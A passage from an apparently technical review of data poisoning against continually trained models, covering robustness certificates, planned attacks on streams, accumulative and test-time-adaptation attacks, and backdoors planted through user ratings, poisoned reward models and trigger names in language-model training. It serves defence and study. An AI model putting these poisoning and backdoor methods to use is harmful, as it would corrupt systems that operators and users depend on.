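Separate models can also check the data. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, trained three models on different properties of files and let a new file into the training data only if all three agreed. The filter stopped 95.6 per cent of the most heavily modified poison and kept 84.5 per cent of the clean data. The model that examined file structure caught 94.2 per cent of that poison by itself. Dolejš and colleagues tested only one round of poisoning. If the operator later retrained the three models on files they had accepted, an attacker might be able to weaken them gradually too.

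## Proofs of robustness against an attacker who adapts to the learner

A certificate covers every attack within its stated limits, including untried ones. Most certificates against poisoning concern batch training. For example, the 2017 bound of Steinhardt and colleagues applies to a model trained once on clean data plus poison. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how many training labels an attacker must change to alter a linear classifier's answer on one test point. They prove that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they compute lower and upper bounds instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes certificates for gradient-based training against an attacker who knows the data, the starting parameters and all the settings.

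A certificate that covers every permitted change to a known data set also covers an attacker who makes those changes one at a time. But the operator of a live stream can't calculate such a certificate in advance, because the future honest examples are unknown. The attacker can also see how the honest examples have changed the model before choosing the next poison. For example, an attacker may want to move a running average away from its true value in either direction. An attacker who prepares all the poison beforehand has to pick a direction, while one who watches the average can push it further in whichever direction chance has already moved it.

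### Poisoning as a control problem

In control engineering, a controller repeatedly observes the state of a system and chooses an input to steer it. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attacker as a controller. The state is the current model together with the honest example that has just arrived. The input is the poisoned example that the attacker puts in its place. At each step the attacker pays

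λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change to the example)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker tries to minimise the total cost, with a cost t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ. In the experiments γ was 0.99.

This attacker knows the learner's update rule and everything that has arrived so far, but not the future examples or the distribution they come from. Wang and Chaudhuri's attackers, by contrast, knew the whole stream. To make up for the missing knowledge, Zhang and colleagues use model predictive control, a standard engineering method:

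1. Estimate the distribution of honest data from the examples seen so far.
2. Draw an imaginary future stream from that estimate.
3. Find the sequence of poisoned examples that would cost least over the next h steps.
4. Send only the first of them, see what happens, and plan again.

They also built an attacker that uses reinforcement learning. Before the attack, it trains a neural network to choose the poison based on the current state, and it does not need a formula for the learner's update rule.

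In a small test, the victim was a clustering algorithm tracking the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1. The attacker wanted it to place them at −3 and +3. These are the total costs after 500 steps:

| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimises only the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows the whole future stream | 1,256 |

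Both attackers who looked ahead came within 1 per cent of the one who knew the future. The short-sighted attacker did badly because one poisoned example moves the model only slightly, so the immediate benefit rarely justifies a large change, even though it lasts for many steps. The other attackers made large changes early and then needed only small ones to hold the model in place.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten real data sets, with streams of 300 examples. On seven of them, planning 80 steps ahead matched the attacker who knew the future. On the other three, computing time limited the planner to 20 steps, and reinforcement learning did better. Planning could take up to 24 hours per stream on a 12-core processor, or about five minutes per poisoned example, which would be too slow against many live systems.

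They also proved a limit on what an attacker loses by not knowing the honest distribution, but it is far weaker than the experimental results. If C is the highest possible cost of one step and δ measures the error in the estimated distribution, the loss is at most

γCδ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the total cost of any attack is at most 100C, so the limit is informative only if δ is below about 0.01. For a stream drawn from 1,000 distinct examples, the formula would need about 14 million observations to guarantee anything at 95 per cent confidence. In the real-data tests, the attackers had seen only 1,000 examples beforehand, but they could alter every example in the stream, and the honest distribution never changed.

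### Bounding the long-run damage

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use the same view of the learner to protect it. They know of no earlier certificate against an attacker who reacts to the model. In their setting, each new example is poison with a fixed probability ν and otherwise comes from an unchanging honest distribution. The attacker sees every previous state of the model before choosing each poison example from a permitted set, which could represent a filter such as a limit on length.

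They bound the average of some loss ℓ(θₜ) over an unlimited time. The best possible attack is the solution of a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, which is usually impossible to calculate directly. But any function V of the model gives a bound. Write θ′ for the next model and E for the average over the random choice of example, and suppose that

ℓ(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) ≤ B

for every model θ and every permitted poison. Then the long-run average loss is at most B. To see why, add up the inequality over T steps. The V terms cancel except for the first and the last, and dividing by T makes their difference negligible as T grows. The attacker can raise the loss above B at one step only by using up some of V, and has to rebuild V before doing so again.

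As an example, take a learner that estimates an average. After each example z, it updates its estimate θ to

θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz

where η is the step size. Let the true average be 0 and the standard deviation of the honest data be 1. Suppose that 5 per cent of the examples are poison, and that a filter limits poison to values between −4 and 4. The loss is the squared error, θ². With η = 0.01 and V(θ) = 100θ², the left side of the inequality is largest when the attacker sends a 4 with the same sign as θ. It is then

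−0.99θ² + 0.396|θ| + 0.0175

which is never more than 0.057. Taking the square root, no attacker can push the typical (root mean square) error above 0.24 in the long run. Other multiples of θ² also give valid bounds, and the best, about 87θ², is only slightly tighter.

This table shows the results for other step sizes. The steady attack always sends 4, and the last column gives the number of honest examples needed to move the estimate halfway to a new average after a genuine change.

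| Step size | Error without attack | Error under steady attack | Proved limit | Examples to move halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 693 |

Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 nearly halves the proved limit but makes learning ten times slower. Another tenfold reduction slows learning by the same factor but lowers the limit only a little, because the limit never falls below 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, the amount by which the poison shifts the average of the whole stream. Kloft and Laskov's limit for the moving centre is slightly higher, at ν/(1 − ν) radii, because their filter moves with the centre.

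The certificate depends on poison arriving at random. A stream of 2,000 examples with 5 per cent poison contains 100 poisoned examples on average. If all 100 arrive in a row and η is 0.01, they move the estimate from 0 to about 2.5. The root mean square error over the whole stream is then about 0.55, more than twice the proved limit. The certificate therefore does not cover an attacker who can choose when to send data, even if the total share of poison stays the same.

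### Using the certificate to choose settings

An operator can also use the certificate to choose a learner's settings. Bose and colleagues pick the settings that minimise

(loss without an attack) + κ × (certified loss under attack)

where a larger κ puts more weight on robustness. Since the operator doesn't know the honest distribution in advance, they average this quantity over related tasks for which data already exist.

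Bose and colleagues applied this to a linear classifier that takes one gradient step per example on the SVM's hinge loss plus a regularisation penalty of strength σ. If all examples have length at most 1, the penalty keeps the length of the weight vector below 1/σ. This limits the hinge loss to 1 + 1/σ, which is about 334 for the weakest penalty they tried and 18 for the strongest. A classifier that has learned nothing has a loss of 1, so a useful certificate must be much tighter. To calculate one, they restrict V to quadratic functions and replace the yes-or-no question of whether each honest example falls inside the margin with a number between 0 and 1. This turns the search for the bound into convex problems that standard software can solve, but it can make the bound looser than necessary.

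The tests used three image collections, including handwritten digits. An existing neural network and a further compression step reduced each image to 30 features. For the digits 1 and 7, Bose and colleagues chose the learning rate and σ using four other pairs of digits. They calculated certificates for poison shares of 1 to 5 per cent and ran three attacks on the tuned learner. One attack flipped labels, and the other two used the model's current gradient to search for harmful features. The loss under attack was always below the certificate. Bose and colleagues plotted the two side by side but did not state the size of the gap.

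Weak attacks may explain some of that gap. None of the three attacks accounted for later steps, and doing so made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The difference may be smaller here, because the attacker faces no penalty for poison within the permitted set and so has no reason to hold back early on.

Bose and colleagues also tuned a model that scores a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness, using ratings from the public HelpSteer data set. Such ratings often come from unvetted users. Badly chosen settings left the model open to attack, and settings with lower certificates were more robust.

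Their results for estimating an average are harder to interpret. Their defence adds random noise to each update, and they tuned the shape of that noise on ten simulated distributions. They report much lower errors with the defence than without it on 50 new distributions, each with 20 dimensions. However, the noise appears in their formula for the certificate only in a term that raises the bound, so the theory does not explain the improvement.

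### Guarantees under other limits

Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. Later studies of streams under attack mostly change what the attacker can do. In Hu and Duan's 2026 analysis of learning from successive batches, the attacker knows the current model and the new batch. Hu and Duan describe a repeated game in which the attacker tries to maximise the excess error on all the tasks so far. The attacker can shift the data or make them noisier, within a limit on the average squared size of the changes to each poisoned batch. Hu and Duan's guarantee covers only a fixed number of poisoned batches, whereas Bose and colleagues allow poisoning to continue forever but prove only that the damage stays bounded.

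*Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements* (2026) analyses a learner that collects measurements from many machines, some of which an attacker controls. The learner keeps a separate running average for each machine, so a compromised machine can corrupt only its own average. An operator who knows where each training example came from could separate the data in the same way to limit the damage from a burst of poisoned examples.

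*Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proves an error bound for a learner that estimates how a physical system responds to its inputs. The learner minimises the size of its errors rather than their squares, which limits the effect of a single extreme measurement. With the right step size, its estimate never moves further from the true answer. But the formulas for that step size use information about the true answer that a real learner doesn't have.

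### Robust statistics in a single pass

In the running-average example, the damage is proportional to how far the poison is allowed to be from the truth. This is a serious weakness when there are many features. As with the outlier filters, honest points then lie far from the centre, so a distance filter that keeps them must also accept poison that is just as far away.

*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for estimating the average of the honest data with an error that does not grow with the number of features. If the honest data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the error is at most a constant times √ν, where ν is the fraction of poisoned data. For 5 per cent poison, √ν is 0.22. The method looks for directions in which the data vary suspiciously widely, because poison that moves the average far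 also increases the variance in that direction. It gives less weight to points far out in those directions, and repeats until the remaining variance is small enough to guarantee an accurate estimate.

Earlier methods of this kind had to store the whole data set, but a streaming learner sees each example only once. Diakonikolas and colleagues store the filters instead. Each round applies the existing filters to fresh examples, measures the remaining variance and adds another filter. For d features, this needs memory roughly proportional to d, whereas earlier methods with comparable guarantees needed at least d². They extend the approach to linear and logistic regression, with errors also proportional to √ν under suitable conditions on the data.

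The method needs about d²/ν examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 features and 5 per cent poison, that is two billion. The attacker may know the algorithm but has to choose one corrupted distribution before the stream starts, and every example comes from it independently. The proof does not cover an attacker who can watch the filters develop and change the poison between rounds. The honest distribution is also fixed, so the proof does not allow for concept drift. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how close real attacks come to the bound.

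Hiding which examples the learner will use can remove some of an attacker's advantage. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare adaptive attackers, who see the sample before corrupting it, with oblivious attackers, who commit beforehand. They prove that any method that works against oblivious attackers also works against adaptive ones if the learner collects a much larger sample and trains on a random part of it. For a method that uses n examples, their proof requires a sample that grows as n⁴, or on the order of a trillion examples for n = 1,000. They also show that some increase is unavoidable, because estimating how many different values a data source can produce may take roughly the square of the sample size needed against an oblivious attacker when the attacker can see the data before deleting some of it. According to the October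 2026 version of their paper, later work found a task with infinitely many possible examples in which no finite sample is enough against an adaptive attacker. An online learner also has to update before it can collect the larger sample.

### How much poison any learner can tolerate

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li considered an attacker who knows the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. They proved that a learner with a target error of ε can tolerate a share of poison of at most ε/(1 + ε), but the attack in their proof does not use the attacker's knowledge of the learner.

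Suppose there are four kinds of e-mail. The first is always spam and the second is always legitimate. One of the other two, A and B, is spam and the other is legitimate, and the filter has to learn which. The target error is 10 per cent, and A and B each make up 10 per cent of their true class. If A is spam, 100 honest spam examples contain 90 of the first kind and 10 of A, and the attacker adds ten copies of B labelled as spam. If B is spam, the honest examples contain 10 of B instead of A, and the attacker adds ten copies of A labelled as spam. The filter sees the same 110 examples either way. The attacker does the same with the legitimate examples, so the filter can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10 per cent of each class. The poison makes up 10 of every 110 examples, or 9.1 per cent, which is the limit for a target error of 10 per cent.

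Kearns and Li also proved that if the share of poison is below ε/4, or 2.5 per cent in this example, a learner will succeed with high probability by finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample. This holds even if the attacker knows the learner's state. They note that their results also cover an attacker who may alter any fixed share of the sample, including in bursts, which Bose and colleagues' certificate does not allow. But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing, and the learner needs the whole sample to do it. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether learning is harder for efficient algorithms when the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt. They found that the answer differs dramatically between learners that must work for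 any distribution of data and those that face one fixed distribution.

A learner also needs more data as the share of poison approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if the share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + D/Δ examples, where ε is the target error and D measures how complex the possible rules are. If ε is 10 per cent, reducing Δ from one percentage point to a tenth of a point raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000.

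The limit can be much lower for a learner that sees only one class, such as an anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic. Kearns and Li studied rules that require certain yes-or-no features to be present or absent. With n features and examples of only one class, the tolerable share of poison is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error. For 101 features and a target error of 10 per cent, that is less than one poisoned example in a thousand.

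## Neural networks that keep learning after deployment

Bose and colleagues' certificate does not cover neural networks. All of a network's predictions depend on the same layers of parameters, so training on one kind of input can change its answers to quite different inputs. Without comparable proofs, most of what we know about poisoning these networks after deployment comes from experiments.

### Accumulative poisoning

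An ordinary attack on an online learner reduces its accuracy a little with each poisoned batch, so an operator who monitors accuracy has time to stop training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack without this gradual decline. In its accumulative phase, many poisoned batches leave accuracy almost unchanged but prepare the network to fail when it trains on one later batch, called the trigger batch, which can consist entirely of unpoisoned examples.

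An honest batch can do harm because of how gradient descent works. If S is the new batch and V is a set of validation data, one training step on S changes the loss on V by about

−η ∇ℓ(V) · ∇ℓ(S)

where η is the learning rate. Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the loss falls. If they are (3, 1) and (2, 1) and η is 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.7. Suppose the accumulative phase has moved the network to a point where the gradient of S is (−2, 1) instead. The same step then raises the loss by about 0.5. To get there without being noticed, the attacker designs poisoned batches whose gradients mostly agree with those of honest data but also push the network towards such a point.

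Pang and colleagues tested the attack on a network that sorts small images into ten classes. After 20,000 clean updates and 1,000 poisoned ones, its accuracy was still 82.1 per cent. A single update on a clean batch then reduced it to 27.7 per cent. Poisoned data made up less than 5 per cent of the data the network had trained on.

That result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices send in updates to train a shared model. The attacker could alter those updates directly. An attacker who could alter only the training images did much less damage. An unpoisoned trigger batch then reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and an optimised poisoned one by about 11. When the attacker controlled only 10 per cent of each batch, the drop was between 2 and 6 points. The attacker also had to know the network's current parameters and have the trigger batch in advance.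 On a public stream, an attacker could probably have that batch in advance only by supplying it.

Accuracy monitoring misses the accumulative phase because the attacker ends it before accuracy falls below a chosen level. Monitoring detects the collapse only after it has happened. Pang and colleagues also tried four anomaly detectors, and all of them rated the accumulative poison as more normal than ordinary poison.

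Gradient clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set limit, worked better when the limit was strict. These are the accuracies after the final batch in the federated tests:

| Limit on update length | One poisoned batch | Accumulative phase, then an honest batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

A clipping limit of 10 prevents most of the damage from a single poisoned batch but hardly affects the accumulative attack. A limit of 0.1 nearly stops both, but strict clipping, like a low learning rate, also slows learning from honest data.

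Testing each update before release, as Bursztein recommends for spam filters, should reveal the collapse before it affects users. But rolling back one update would restore a network that the attacker had already prepared. The operator would need a copy from before the accumulative phase, which in this experiment meant going back 1,000 updates.

### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the inputs it receives in use. A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly in fog, for example, and nobody is available to label the foggy pictures. Many methods therefore make two changes for each incoming batch. They take a small training step that makes the network's predictions more confident, and they recalculate the statistics used in its normalisation layers. These layers rescale each internal value h to

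(h − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value across the batch.

The network rescales every input in a batch using the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, so one user's input can affect another's result. Suppose a batch contains 19 honest images whose values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds one image with a value of 20. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. Without the attacker's image, rescaling would have left an honest image's value of 2 unchanged, but now it reduces that value to about 0.22.

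Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used this effect to make a network assign a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered image. The attack succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, when the attacker controlled 5 per cent of the batch. Another early study, *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), reported that as few as 10 poisoned inputs could cut a model's accuracy from 76 to 42 per cent.

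In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), Su, Li and colleagues argued that such results overstate the danger. Wu and colleagues' attacker knew the network's current parameters and could see other users' images, which might require an insider. In the other study, all the poison arrived before any honest input. Su and colleagues' attacker knew only the original network, which is often public, and the answers to the attacker's own inputs. The attacker used these answers to train a copy that followed the real network as it changed, and used the copy to design more poison.

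They tested this attacker on a stream of corrupted images, half of them poisoned. The table shows the error rate on the unpoisoned images for five adaptation methods. The third column gives the results for Wu and colleagues' attack, modified to fit the new restrictions.

| Method | No attack | Modified 2023 attack | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
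| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Without adaptation, the network's error rate was 43.8 per cent. When half the stream was poisoned, CoTTA and ROID still did better than this, but TENT did worse. Poisoning only 10 per cent of the inputs nearly doubled the error rate of TENT, the simplest of the five methods, from 20.7 to 39.2 per cent.

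The two groups also measured different kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues mainly distorted the statistics of the batch containing the victim's image, whereas Su and colleagues studied whether poison does lasting damage to the network. A service that processes different users' inputs in the same batch is still exposed to distorted statistics. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a newer attack that uses these statistics to control the labels of selected images.

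### Defences for test-time adaptation

Su and colleagues started with a method that only makes predictions more confident, and added defences one at a time. They tested each combination against two kinds of poison, one that leaves the network's predictions uncertain and one that makes them confident but wrong. The figures are error rates on unpoisoned images.

| Defences in use | Uncertain poison | Confidently wrong poison |
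|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip inputs with uncertain predictions | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require similar predictions for altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also use a slow-moving average of the network | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| Also reset some parameters at random | 20.3% | 20.4% |

Skipping uncertain inputs works much like Collinge and colleagues' rejection rule, and has the same weakness against poison designed to pass it. Comparing each image with altered copies helped much more and, together with the moving average, brought the error rate close to the 19.7 per cent measured without an attack. The moving average keeps 99.9 per cent of its previous value at each update, so a short attack has little effect on it. Random resets helped when used alone but added nothing to the other three defences.

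These defences did well against attacks that accounted for the confidence test, but the attacker did not design the poison to survive the altered copies. The same is true of a newer defence in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026). It makes several altered copies of each image, for example by blurring them, and compares the features the network extracts. It then drops the version that agrees least with the others and combines the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree. The network uses this combined prediction both as its answer and for its next update.

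Every copy has been smoothed in some way, which weakens the fine patterns that most such attacks rely on, so an attacked original is likely to stand out from its copies. Koziak and Guo report better resistance on three image collections and competitive accuracy on clean data. However, the attacker prepared the poison in advance on a different network, so the tests do not show what happens when an attacker also targets the copies.

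Other defences protect the shared statistics. Wu and colleagues combined statistics from the original training data with those of the current batch, and found this effective when the network had also been trained to resist altered images. Koziak and Guo describe MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with statistics based on the median. In the example with 20 images, the attacker's extreme value would barely move the median, the property ANTIDOTE relied on.

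### One poisoned task in a series

In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks, often without keeping the data from earlier ones. *PACOL* showed that poison in one task can damage what the network learned from another. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* tests an attacker who can change only one task and can't see the network or any other data.

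In the main experiment, a network learned 100 image classes split across six tasks. The attacker applied a standard image corruption, such as blurring, to every image in one task without changing the labels. The network's final accuracy fell from 48.8 to 39.1 per cent, partly because it did worse on the other tasks. When a network trained on all 100 classes together, the same corruption reduced accuracy only on the corrupted classes.

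The proposed defence saves a copy of the network before each task and measures how much the network's internal activity changes during training. If the change grows more steeply from layer to layer than it did on an early clean task, the defence restores the copy and skips the task. It detected 80 per cent of these attacks and 60 per cent of attacks that corrupted only half the classes in a task.

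The reported overall accuracy of 92.3 per cent for the first type of attack is only slightly above what a detector would score by never raising an alarm, since 92 per cent of the test tasks were clean. Judging from the figures, the defence also wrongly rejected about 7 per cent of clean tasks. Out of 100 tasks, it would skip about six poisoned ones and six clean ones, and the network would learn nothing from the clean tasks it skipped.

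### Poisoned feedback from users

Companies that run language models may periodically retrain them on users' ratings of their answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The attacker can write prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers, so the attacker uses prompts that sometimes lead the model to state a falsehood and rates the false answers positively.

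In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 2,000 rated answers, 10 per cent of them poisoned. Before this training, the model chose the false claim in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions about invented creatures. Afterwards, it did so in 51 or 65 per cent, depending on the prompts used in the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

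Adding honest ratings did little to reduce the effect of the poisoned ones. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34 per cent of the time without poisoning and 73 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among about 10,000 honest ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and do not counteract them. The online learner with 10,000 features had the same problem.

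The attack was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 ratings in total, the model reverted to its original answers about the creatures and the news. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false claims in 16 per cent of its answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach and appeared in 60 per cent of the model's solutions after the original 2,000 ratings.

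The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues got the multiple-choice results above with the KTO method. With DPO, another common method, the corresponding figure for the invented creatures was only about 11 per cent. *PoisonBench* (2024) also found differences between methods, and IPO resisted its attack best. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards that the open models they tested lacked.

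Some companies use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then use that model to train the language model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) tested reward models trained on data in which some examples contained a secret trigger word and had misleading ratings. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, accuracy on ordinary examples was 74.4 per cent, slightly higher than without poison, so a test without the trigger would have missed the attack. On examples with the trigger, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 28.2 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even 0.5 per cent poison reduced it to 42.5 per cent.

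A corrupted reward model does not always corrupt the language model trained with it. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the same study found that poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the data did not give the language model a backdoor that worked for all requests.

### When clean data make poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data made poisoned data effective, although operators usually expect clean data to dilute poison or, at worst, have no effect on it. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts without the name, the trained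 copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. With 30,000 examples in total, the model gave no German answers when all the examples were clean or all were poisoned, but 59 per cent of its answers were in German when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned.

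Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three other experiments. In one, the poison was obsolete bird names, which can lead a model to write as if it were the 19th century. In another, the training data paired examples of cheating on tasks with an instruction to cheat. The third used a small image classifier and handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and falsely labelled as a 7. The table shows how often the trigger produced the unwanted behaviour.

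| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes in a 19th-century style | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned (broadly harmful) answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the digit experiment, the patch almost always made the classifier read digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, even without the added clean data. Adding the clean data spread this error to digits that had never been poisoned.

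The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (writing lists of numbers) and the name Michael, so the model could associate German with either. Training favours the task because it makes up much more of each example. An ordinary question that mentions Michael doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the model answers it in English. When training also includes clean examples, which contain the same task without German, the model learns to associate German with the name.

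A simple regression model gives the strength of the effect as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists associating German with the task and with the name. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 1,000 perfectly matching clean examples raises it to 0.37, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

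The experiments mostly agree with the formula. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the models gave no German answers. Removing the names from all prompts also eliminated the effect. However, the formula doesn't explain why one model learned the German backdoor from poisoned examples alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

### Why testing each batch separately can fail

Suppose an operator checks each week's data by training a copy of the model on that week alone. If the 5,000 poisoned lists all arrive in the same week, the copy shows no sign of German and the operator accepts them. When the operator later retrains on the whole archive, the unpoisoned lists from other weeks supply the missing contrast and the backdoor appears. A test of the finished model would also miss the backdoor unless a test question mentioned Michael.

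An outlier filter applied to each batch would have a similar problem, because the harm depends on data outside the batch. RONI does combine each candidate with honest messages, but its validation mail would not contain the trigger. A better check would train one model on the new batch and earlier data of the same kind, and compare it with a model trained without the batch. This would take a lot of compute for a large language model, and the operator would still have to guess which feature might be the trigger.

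The result may not apply to every online learner. Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean examples in one training run, but on a real stream they could arrive weeks apart. When training batches contained less than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the effect again. An operator who trains only on new data might therefore be less vulnerable than one who retrains on a shuffled archive, but the experiments did not test this directly.

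The effect also depended on the optimisation method. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic online algorithm, one of the language models never learned the German backdoor. In the bird-name experiment, the same method still passed on the 19th-century style, but the style was no longer tied to the name.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from different sources. They have not tested this defence. It could stop a model from using a source's format as a trigger, but it wouldn't remove a trigger that is part of the text itself, such as a common name. The operator could still record the source of each example where the model can't see it, to help trace and remove poison later.
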